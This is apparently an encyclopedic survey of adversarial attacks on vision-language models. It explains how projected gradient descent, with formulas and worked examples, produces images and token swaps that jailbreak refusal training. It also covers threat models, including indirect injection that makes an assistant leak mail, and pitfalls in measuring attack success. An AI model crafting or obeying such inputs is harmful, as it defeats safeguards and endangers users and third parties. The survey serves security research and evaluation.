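# Adversarial images and token substitutions that bypass the output restrictions of vision-language models

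## How a vision-language model reads images and text, and how it learns to refuse

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, read out a street sign or answer a question about a chart. Developers train VLMs to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, but since 2023 researchers have shown that optimised inputs can get around this training. Some of these inputs are images whose pixels a program has altered, often by amounts too small to notice. Others are texts in which a program has swapped words or parts of words until the model stops refusing. Why these inputs work depends on how a VLM turns images and text into numbers and how it learns to refuse.

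### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bus and types "What colour is the bus?" The photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into vectors (long lists of numbers) that the language model can use, cuts this grid into square patches and computes a vector for each one. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's open Gemma 3 models cut an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which yields a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. The models then average the vectors of neighbouring patches, which reduces the total to 256.

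A language model cannot use these vectors as they stand. Its own inputs are tokens, units of text drawn from a fixed vocabulary, each of them a word or part of one. Inside the model a vector called an embedding represents each token. A projection layer has to carry the image vectors into the same space. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this in about the simplest way possible for LLaVA, an open VLM that many later attack studies used as a test case. The encoder g, a model named CLIP, turns the image X into features Z = g(X), and a single matrix W converts the features:

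H = W · Z

Each vector in H has the same length as a word embedding. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The language model then processes image and word vectors in the same way. In its summary of the Qwen 2.5 VL models, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token".

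The question about the bus takes a shorter route. The software splits it into a handful of tokens and looks up the embedding of each in a table. The language model now has one sequence, image vectors and text vectors together, and computes from it a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely is this token to come next? The software picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If the answer so far is "The bus is", the token "red" might have a probability of 0.9 and "orange" one of 0.04. The probability of a whole answer y of L tokens is the product of the single steps:

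p(y | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | image, question, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to L

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages to make this product large for good answers. They first adjusted only the matrix W, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then adjusted W and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. They kept the vision encoder frozen in both stages. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, still describe encoder, projection and language model as the prevailing design, although some newer models have no separate encoder. They add that developers often freeze the encoder during this kind of training, which may leave it with no defence against manipulated images.

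### Pixels and tokens

A colour value in an ordinary digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, but the steps are fine enough to treat the value as continuous. Making one pixel slightly brighter shifts the patch vector slightly, and with it the probabilities of the next token. Someone with the model's weights can calculate, for all the pixels at once, which way to change each one to raise or lower a chosen probability.

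An attacker cannot change text by arbitrarily small amounts. One can shift the embedding of "bus" slightly on paper, but the shifted vector will almost never match an entry in the embedding table, so no user could type it. The attacker therefore has to exchange whole tokens and test the results, using the gradient at best as a guide to promising exchanges. Images avoid this obstacle because their vectors need not match any entry in the table. For this reason, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, considered adversarial images "orders of magnitude simpler to create".

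The space of possible images is also far larger than the space of possible text. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM in which a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much room as 32 tokens. Such an image can have 256^(3×224×224) different contents, about 10^362507, while 32 tokens from a dictionary of 10,000 words allow 10^128. The image space helps an attacker mainly because it is smooth enough to search by following a gradient. Its size alone would not help much, since even the text space is too large to search exhaustively.

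### Where refusals come from

After its initial training, a language model continues text the way a web page would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy at OpenAI, which produced the InstructGPT models, became the pattern for much of the field. Hired labellers first wrote example answers, and the team trained the language model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called instruction tuning. Labellers then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to increase the predicted reward.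 The ranking and reward steps are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

This training produces refusals only if the examples and rankings favour them. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse. Anthropic researchers collected separate sets of preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers wrote prompts that were likely to draw harmful responses and then marked the less harmful of the model's replies (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful output than models trained for both.

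What comes out of such training is a shift in probabilities. After a request that resembles the ones in the training data, tokens that open a refusal become likely and tokens that open a compliant answer become unlikely. The weights contain no rule that forbids an answer, and the formula above gives every possible answer some probability, however small. (A company may place separate filters around its model, but these are not part of it.)

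Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model the same dangerous technical question in two wordings. It refused the one that sounded more like a plan and answered the other in full. They argue that training had taught o3 a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable intentions, and that a neutral wording hides the intention. For GPT-5 they changed the reward to r = h · s, where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, each scored between 0 and 1. A fully unsafe answer then scores zero, however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer scores higher than a bare refusal. This moves the judgement from the request to the output, but it is still a training reward and so still produces a tendency.

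Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open language models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a refusal in some runs and a full or partial answer in others. Some of this variation is noise in the grading, which Larsen had another language model do. Responses varied by far the most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests concerning self-harm.

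VLMs inherit these tendencies but can lose some of them during training. The language model has usually been trained for safety before a vision encoder is connected to it, as *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) notes, and later training on images may weaken the effect even if the images are harmless. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) reports this weakening in all three VLMs studied, with and without an attack. That is a small sample, and the models' developers had not disclosed their safety measures in detail.

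Models also refuse less reliably on types of task that their safety training did not cover. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a VLM refused 78.0% of harmful requests phrased as questions about an image, but only 9.7% when the user asked it to mark where something was in the image. After this gap was found, additional training on refusals raised the second figure to 96.5%.

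For the same reason, models rarely refuse every harmful request even before an attack. Qi and colleagues paired an ordinary photograph with 40 harmful instructions, drew ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4 and read them all. Without any manipulation, the model complied in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the category of harm.

### Loss, gradient and adversarial examples

Optimising an input against a model began in image classification, about ten years before these VLMs. A classifier assigns a probability to each of several labels. Its loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse, commonly −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. One can also keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input value changes. An adversarial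 example is an input that someone has optimised to make a model behave wrongly, which for a classifier can be done by moving the input values in the direction that raises the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. For an image x and a wrong label l they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies

f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1,

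where f is the classifier. They found a suitable change for every image they tried, on every network in the study. In one demonstration the altered pictures looked the same as before to a human eye, and the network labelled every one of them an ostrich. Ordinary noise is much less harmful. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still got the correct label about half the time, whereas the optimised changes, some sixteen times weaker, brought the accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks for which nobody had optimised them, though the share ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

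In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many pixels. For example, a toy classifier might tell handwritten 3s from 7s by multiplying each of 784 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results, with a positive total meaning "3". Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain image has a total of 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for "3" and a loss of 0.31. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 0.002 per pixel, or 1.57 across all 784. The total falls to −0.57, the probability of "3" drops to 0.36 and the loss rises to 1.02, so the classifier labels the image a 7. If the signs of the shifts were random, they would largely cancel out, typically changing the total by about 0.06.

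In general, the total moves by ε · m · n, where ε is the size of the shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of input values. The effect therefore grows with n even if the change to each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with the same weights, a shift of a single brightness level, 1/255, would move the total by almost 12. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. On a real classifier for 3s and 7s, changes along the sign of the gradient raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

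Work on text followed from about 2017. HotFlip, for example, uses the gradient to estimate which token replacement changes the loss most. The first results on VLMs appeared in mid-2023. Qi and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues took a standard technique for images, projected gradient descent (repeated small steps along the gradient, each followed by a return to the allowed range), and applied it to models that write. Since there is no correct label in this setting, the loss is −log p for some text that the model would normally not produce, and the optimisation lowers it. Carlini and colleagues obtained the text they wanted in every trial on LLaVA and two other open VLM designs, while the text-based attacks available at the time succeeded in at most 8% of trials against Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could work with many requests,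 including kinds that were not used in its optimisation.

### Jailbreaks and how to count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks are ordinary text written without optimisation, such as a request to play a role. An adversarial example that only makes a VLM miscount the people in a photograph is not a jailbreak.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the restricted output under a stated scoring rule. A judge, which may be a person, a word search or another model, marks each response 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the rate is the average of the marks. The rate depends heavily on the rule. For example, Carlini and colleagues counted any output containing the target word as a success, even if the reply began with an insult and then took it back.

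Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how far such choices can distort a comparison. Most studies count the requests for which at least one try succeeds, but they differ in how many tries each request gets. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 98%. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 descendant of HotFlip, but it gave its own method 392 tries per request and GCG only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, without any attack, and got at least one "success" for 83% of them. This was partly because many of the requests were not harmful; one asked how the paid subscriptions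 of adult websites work.

Errors by the judge add a further distortion. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because its mistakes lean towards false alarms on one model and towards missed successes on the other, it reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

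## What the attacker is assumed to know and want

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker was allowed to know and do. For attacks on vision-language models, the threat model must specify how much access the attacker has, whether the attacker is the model's user or someone else, and which output counts as success. Two studies can both report that an altered image defeated a model but describe quite different dangers because their threat models differ.

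### Access to the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more strictly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where the attacker also knows the training data. In studies of VLMs, the term usually requires only the weights. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) point out in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that this assumption holds for any open-source model.

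In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns. The attacker can optimise an input on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the hidden one, and hope that the input also works on the hidden model. Alternatively, the attacker can query the hidden model repeatedly, changing the input after each response. The difficulty of this second method depends on how much information the model returns. For example, if a classifier labels a picture "cat" and also reports a probability, an attacker who sees that probability fall from 0.71 to 0.69 knows that the last change helped. If the classifier returns only the label, most changes reveal nothing. Some language model services likewise return token probabilities, while others return only text. NIST therefore lists withholding the probabilities and capping the number of queries among the measures open to a provider.

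A grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its weights. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that every customer has. This makes them easy to attempt, but it doesn't mean they will succeed.

### The user and the third party

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two attackers. A malicious user wants output that the developer has restricted, and writes the request, chooses the image and reads the answer. A malicious third party prepares an image or text that an honest user's assistant will later process, perhaps in an email, and may never talk to the model directly. NIST makes the same distinction, calling the two cases direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection, and adds that the user is often the victim in the indirect case. For instance, an assistant with access to a mailbox could forward private messages to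 the attacker.

The third party has much less control. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) assumes an attacker who has white-box access to the model but neither sees nor influences what the user asks before or after the query about the altered file. The attacker only has to place the image on a website and draw people there, for example with advertising banners. The chatbot does not need to browse the web, because users bring in outside images themselves.

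Refusal training mainly targets malicious users. A third party may want the model to produce a sentence it would give to anyone, such as a recommendation to visit a certain website. An image that produces this sentence is an adversarial example but not a jailbreak, and it could still work on a model that refuses every harmful request.

### One sentence, any request or a false description

The simplest goal to state is one fixed output. Let x be the image, δ the change to it, q the user's question and t the text that the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for the δ that

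minimises −log p(t | x + δ, q), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. An attacker who wants any false description, rather than a specific one, can replace t with a correct caption and maximise the same expression.

Schlarmann and Hein tried both on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with nine billion parameters, as a third party might. To measure false descriptions, they scored the model's captions by their similarity to captions written by people. The model scored 84.0 on ordinary photographs. The score fell to 9.6 with ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, and to 1.7 with ε = 4/255. The latter is worse than chance, since human captions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures score about 3.0. In one case the model described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

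Forcing the model to produce a fixed output takes more effort. A short false instruction to the user appeared in 52% of trials at ε = 1/255 and in all trials at 4/255. For a longer false medical claim, the rates were 4% and 84%. Schlarmann and Hein had to limit the computing time for these tests and expected more time to raise the rates.

Qi and colleagues assume a more ambitious attacker, who wants a universal jailbreak, meaning one image that works with any harmful instruction. This suits a malicious user, who can reuse the image for every new request or share it. A third party may have an intermediate goal, which is to use an altered image to steer the assistant's behaviour for the rest of the conversation. *Abusing Images and Sounds* calls this dialog poisoning.

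### Who needs an invisible change

Research on adversarial examples has traditionally assumed that the attacker's change to an image must be too small to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small limit. They asked which real attackers face these rules, and sorted the possible cases by what the attacker may submit.

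| What the attacker may submit | Example given by Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody can tell the difference | None found |
| A given input, changed visibly but with its content intact | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam images that deliver an advertisement |
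| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An attack that nobody notices may keep working for longer, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a visible one instead.

The malicious user of a VLM belongs in the last row. Nobody else looks at the image, so it can look like anything. Carlini and colleagues started their attacks from images of random noise and set no effective budget. They reported how far the pixels had moved only to show how easy the attack was, and saw no inherent reason to keep that distance small. Qi and colleagues tested budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and also ran the attack without a limit. Larger budgets helped with some requests but not others. For disinformation, the share of harmful answers from MiniGPT-4 rose from 59% at the smallest budget to 91% without a limit, while for violence and crime it stayed between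 80% and 87%.

Appearance does matter when the attacker is a third party. Schlarmann and Hein chose budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 because an honest user who notices nothing odd is likely to trust the answer. They criticise earlier work on third-party attacks with images and sound for setting no limit on the changes, which users would therefore notice. But the classical assumption is stricter than necessary even here, because someone who finds a picture on a website has usually never seen the original and cannot compare the two. The image only has to look ordinary, which puts this attacker in the third row of the table, with a free choice of starting picture. If the assistant works through a mailbox unattended, there may be no human viewer to deceive. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that a suspicious sound hinders an attack on a voice assistant only if somebody is there to hear it.

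The budget is also a poor measure of what people see. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. This is the largest change any budget could allow, yet the picture looks the same. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to argue that a change can be large by every common pixel measure and still be hard to see.

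These points limit what a defence can guarantee. A model that resists every change up to 4/255 may still fail when the change is 32/255, and a malicious user is free to make the larger change. Qi and colleagues conclude that the small bounds behind many defences no longer apply to jailbreaks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that research on language models almost always allows attackers to submit any input. Small bounds still have some value as a minimum test, because a model that fails at 1/255 will also fail against an attacker with more freedom.

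### Real adversaries and worst cases

Some of these threat models don't represent any particular attacker. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying adversarial examples anyway. One is that real adversaries exist, such as people who try to get malware past a detector. The other is to measure how a system behaves in the worst case, even if no one would try to cause it. For example, engineers may want to know what the worst possible input does to a self-driving car even if they expect no one to cause a crash on purpose. Carlini and colleagues were motivated mainly by the second reason. They looked for any valid input that produced toxic words, because a program can check for those. They thought their attacks would probably also work for real users and third parties.

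How much a result counts depends on the reason for studying the attack. When the goal is to measure worst-case behavior, one successful image proves that a harmful input exists, but a failed search proves little because the search may have been too weak. Carlini and colleagues showed this for text by building test problems for GPT-2, an older language model, that they had already solved by brute force. The better of the two existing attacks solved 11% of them.

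A successful adversarial image tells us little about real attackers unless they would have a reason to go to the trouble of making one. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone would do so for the subtly altered stop signs in many papers on self-driving cars, since it is easier to knock the sign over. Malicious chatbot users also have easy options. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that handwritten jailbreaks still outperformed automated methods on language models. They ask researchers to say whether a paper aims to improve security or scientific understanding. Showing that a model can be made to produce harmful text is useful for security even if "harmful" remains vague, whereas scientific understanding advances faster on narrow, well-defined problems. The small-perturbation problem is one of these, so it is still worth studying, although it describes few real attackers.

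### What open weights change

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone who downloads them carry out white-box attacks. The provider can limit queries or ban accounts on its own servers, but these measures have no effect on a copy running on someone else's computer. Attackers can also use open models as surrogates for developing attacks on closed systems, which outsiders can reach only through an interface. NIST describes open models as a feasible route to attacking such systems.

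Anyone who has the model's weights can remove its refusals with a short round of further training, and then needs no special input. Rando and colleagues note that this attack would have been pointless in image classification, since anyone can make a classifier worse by retraining it. But someone who wants harmful information from a language model does not care if the model gets worse at everything else. An adversarial image is therefore only one of several ways for a malicious user with a downloaded model to get the same output. A third party cannot retrain the victim's assistant and has to work through its inputs. If that assistant runs on an open model, the attacker can prepare and test the image in private, and the victim's provider sees none of the failed attempts.

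### A stated threat and what was tested

The threat model in a research announcement can differ from the one in the experiment, as a June 2026 article from Florida International University about its own research shows. In *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, Zimmerman (2026) describes a picture of a panda that acts like a "skeleton key" on a business's AI agent. Zimmerman warns that small models, like those small businesses use for accounting or customer service, are particularly susceptible, and reports that "microscopic" changes to an image nearly doubled the number of harmful responses.

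In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) tested two open research models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, each with a language model of 13 billion parameters. They optimised the images with the models' own gradients. On a standard set of prompts designed to draw toxic text, the share of toxic outputs more than doubled, from 34% to 69% for BLIP-2 and from 28% to 66% for MiniGPT-4.

The rest of the stated threat goes beyond the evidence. Mia and Amini tested no business agent or closed model, and they tried the images only on the models for which they were made. They also did not compare small models with large ones, so the experiments cannot show that small models are especially susceptible. They discuss defences only as future work. The requests in their tests were themselves harmful or provocative, which fits a malicious user. But the article's opening suggests a third party who tampers with a company's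 assistant, and the study offers no direct evidence for that threat.

A second test used 150 questions about transport, with GPT-5 as the judge. The rate of harmful answers rose from 30% to 75% for BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% for MiniGPT-4. The starting rates show how little these models refused even before the attack. In the example that Mia and Amini print, the request was about rolling through stop signs without being caught by traffic cameras. Given the unaltered image, BLIP-2 repeated the request instead of refusing it. Given the altered image, it listed steps, one of which was to come to a complete stop.

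Mia and Amini call their changes imperceptible, but by two similarity measures their image is more heavily altered than one from an ordinary attack with a budget of 16/255. Schlarmann and Hein already considered that budget large. On the first measure, where 1 means identical to the original picture, Mia and Amini's image scores 0.47 and the ordinary attack's scores 0.60. On the second, where 0 means identical, the scores are 0.63 and 0.48. A malicious user would have no reason to mind visible changes, but a third party might, and they did not ask any human viewers what they noticed.

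## Changing an image with projected gradient descent

Most of the altered images described so far come from projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close variant. PGD changes an image in repeated small steps while keeping the total change within a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD should be the standard test of an image classifier, and the first attacks on VLMs used it almost unchanged.

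### The update rule

Let x be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. PGD starts from an image x⁰, which is either x itself or a random image within the budget. It then computes each new image from the last one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and L(xᵗ, y) is the classifier's loss on it. The gradient ∇L has one entry for every pixel value. The sign function discards the size of each entry and returns +1 where a brighter value would raise the loss and −1 where a darker one would. The step size α, usually a fraction of the budget ε, is how far each pixel value moves in one step.

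Π is the projection. It treats each pixel value separately:

Π(z)ᵢ = min( max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε, 0), xᵢ + ε, 1 )

The projection moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) points out that it also keeps every value within the valid range, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. The x in this formula is always the original image, so ε limits the total change however many steps the attacker takes.

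The attacker can ignore the sizes of the gradient's entries and use only their signs. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible rise is ε · Σ|gᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so leaving an unimportant one alone doesn't allow a larger change to another.

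The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the whole perturbation budget in one step, x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)). This step raises the loss as much as the budget allows if the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, however, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it partway through the step. PGD therefore takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

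### A worked example

Suppose a toy classifier tells cats from dogs in colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 pixel values. It multiplies each value by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get a score s. The probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive score means "cat". One photograph of a cat has a score of 4.0.

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of "cat", and its gradient with respect to pixel value i is −(1 − p) · wᵢ. Because 1 − p is positive, PGD always moves each pixel value against the sign of its weight. With ε = 16/255 and α = 4/255, each step lowers the score by 0.001 × 4/255 × 150,528, or about 2.36.

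| Step | Change to each pixel value | Score | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4/255 | 1.64 | 0.837 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8/255 | −0.72 | 0.327 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 12/255 | −3.08 | 0.044 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 16/255 | −5.44 | 0.004 | 5.45 |
| 5 | 16/255 | −5.44 | 0.004 | 5.45 |

The classifier's output changes from "cat" to "dog" at the second step. By the fourth, the score has moved by about 9.4, and the classifier's confidence in "dog" is higher than its original confidence in "cat". Yet no pixel value has changed by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard to notice in any one pixel.

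The fifth step shows the projection at work. A pixel value at level 120 with a positive weight goes to 116, 112, 108 and 104. The next step would take it to 100, and the projection puts it back to 104. A value that started at level 10 would go to 6, then 2, and then stop at 0. (The table assumes that no pixel is so close to black or white.)

Attacking a linear classifier doesn't really require PGD, since the gradient never changes sign. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 textbook, shows that moving every pixel value by 2|s| / Σ|wᵢ| in the direction that shrinks the score reverses the score's sign without changing its size. For the cat, this is 8/150.5, or about 13.6 brightness levels. Half of that brings the score to zero, so any budget of at least 7/255 is enough to change the label.

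Deep networks offer no such formula, and PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at images about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that a few isolated, much better solutions might exist. But their evidence comes from small classifiers, and on VLMs the outcome still depends a good deal on how well the attacker sets up the search.

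### From a label to a text

For a VLM, the loss is the negative log-probability of a text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as the same sum over tokens that developers use to train these models:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

where x is the image, q the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the text. To get a chosen text, the attacker lowers this loss, which turns the plus sign in the update rule into a minus. To get any wrong answer, the attacker raises the loss of the correct one, as with a classifier.

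For example, take a photograph of a blue bus and the caption "a red bus". Suppose the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.01 and 0.9. Their losses are 0.51, 4.61 and 0.11, which add up to 5.22, nearly all of it from "red". If changes to the pixels raise the probability of "red" to 0.5 and leave the others unchanged, the total loss falls to 1.31 and the probability of the whole caption rises from 0.5% to 27%. The same approach applies to refusals. Training has made the first words of a compliant answer unlikely, and the attacker looks for an image that makes them likely again.

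The software can compute all these probabilities in a single run of the model because it supplies the preceding words of the target. To get the probability of "bus", for example, it gives the model "a red" instead of waiting for the model to write those words. Carlini and colleagues took this shortcut, which is also used in ordinary training.

The gradient then has a longer way to travel than in a classifier. It runs from the token probabilities back through the language model to the image vectors H, through the projection layer to the encoder's features Z, and through the encoder to the pixels. (The projection layer has nothing to do with the projection in PGD.) In a model like the first LLaVA, where H = W · Z, the chain rule gives

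∇ₓL = Jᵀ · Wᵀ · ∇ₕL

∇ₕL contains the rates at which the loss changes with each entry of the image vectors, W is the projection layer's matrix, and J is the matrix containing the rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value.

### Any chosen phrase

Carlini and colleagues tested whether PGD could make a VLM produce a toxic phrase of their choosing. They paired an image with the opening of an ordinary conversation, and optimised the image so that the model's answer would begin with the phrase. They set the models to always pick the most likely token, so that each trial had a definite outcome. The attack succeeded in 100% of trials on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

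The attack's success rate was 100% on every model, so the results differ only in how much the image changed. Carlini and colleagues report this as ℓ2 distortion, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. It averaged 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

These numbers are on a different scale from ε, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. For an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 distortion of 24.3. If the images have the same size and scale, LLaVA's 0.86, spread evenly, is a little over half a brightness level per value, and LLaMA Adapter's 3.91 is about two and a half. The starting images were random noise, however, so the figures don't show how noticeable the changes would be in a photograph.

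By Carlini and colleagues' own averages, LLaVA is three to four and a half times as vulnerable as the other two models, though they describe it as ten times more vulnerable. They take this difference between the models as a sign that small design decisions matter, since all three connect an image encoder to a language model in a similar way.

One version of MiniGPT-4 had instruction tuning only, and the other had RLHF. The attack needed slightly more distortion on average for the RLHF version (2.71 versus 2.51), but the results within each version varied by far more than this. So the test provides no evidence that the additional safety training made the attack harder.

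Producing a short phrase is a modest goal, and the word search used to score these trials did not assess the rest of the answer. A few individual examples went further. One model, asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, wrote a polite complaint when given an unaltered image and a stream of abuse when given an optimised one. In another example, the model refused a request before the attack and complied after it, but Carlini and colleagues thought the advice was rather poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability.

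### One image for many requests

In those trials the attacker optimised an image for a phrase. For their universal jailbreak, Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to y₆₆, about a gender, an ethnic group and humanity as a whole, and looked for the image that made all of them likely at once:

minimise Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x), with x inside the allowed range

The formula measures how likely the model is to write the 66 hostile sentences when it is given only the image, without a text request. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. A handful of examples can be enough for prompt tuning, and they expected that the 66 sentences might likewise shift the model's general behaviour.

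The researchers then tested the finished image with the same 40 harmful instructions they had given MiniGPT-4 alongside an ordinary photograph of a panda. The images with a limit on how much each pixel could change also started from that photograph, while the image without a limit started from noise.

| Image | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
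|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The first and last categories resemble the 66 sentences, so a rise there is less surprising. The sentences contain no disinformation or violence, yet the rates for both rose by 30 points or more at some budget. The attacks on identity groups also targeted groups that the sentences never mentioned, including religious minorities and people with disabilities. Another test, with 1,000 prompts from a different collection, showed a similarly broad effect.

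Some differences between rows are too small to mean much. The percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories, with ten answers per instruction. If so, the gap between 77.7% and 78.5% is one answer out of 130. The last column would cover only three instructions, which may be why it rises and falls as the budget grows.

In a larger, automatic test, Qi and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 1,225 text openings from a collection designed to draw toxic continuations. Perspective, an online service that rates text, scored the results for six kinds of toxicity. With the unaltered panda image, 34.8% of the continuations showed at least one kind. The share rose to 53.6% at ε = 16/255 and 67.2% at ε = 64/255, and removing the limit did not raise it further. A second scoring program gave lower figures but the same pattern, with the share rising from 29.1% for the unaltered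 image to 61.4% at ε = 64/255.

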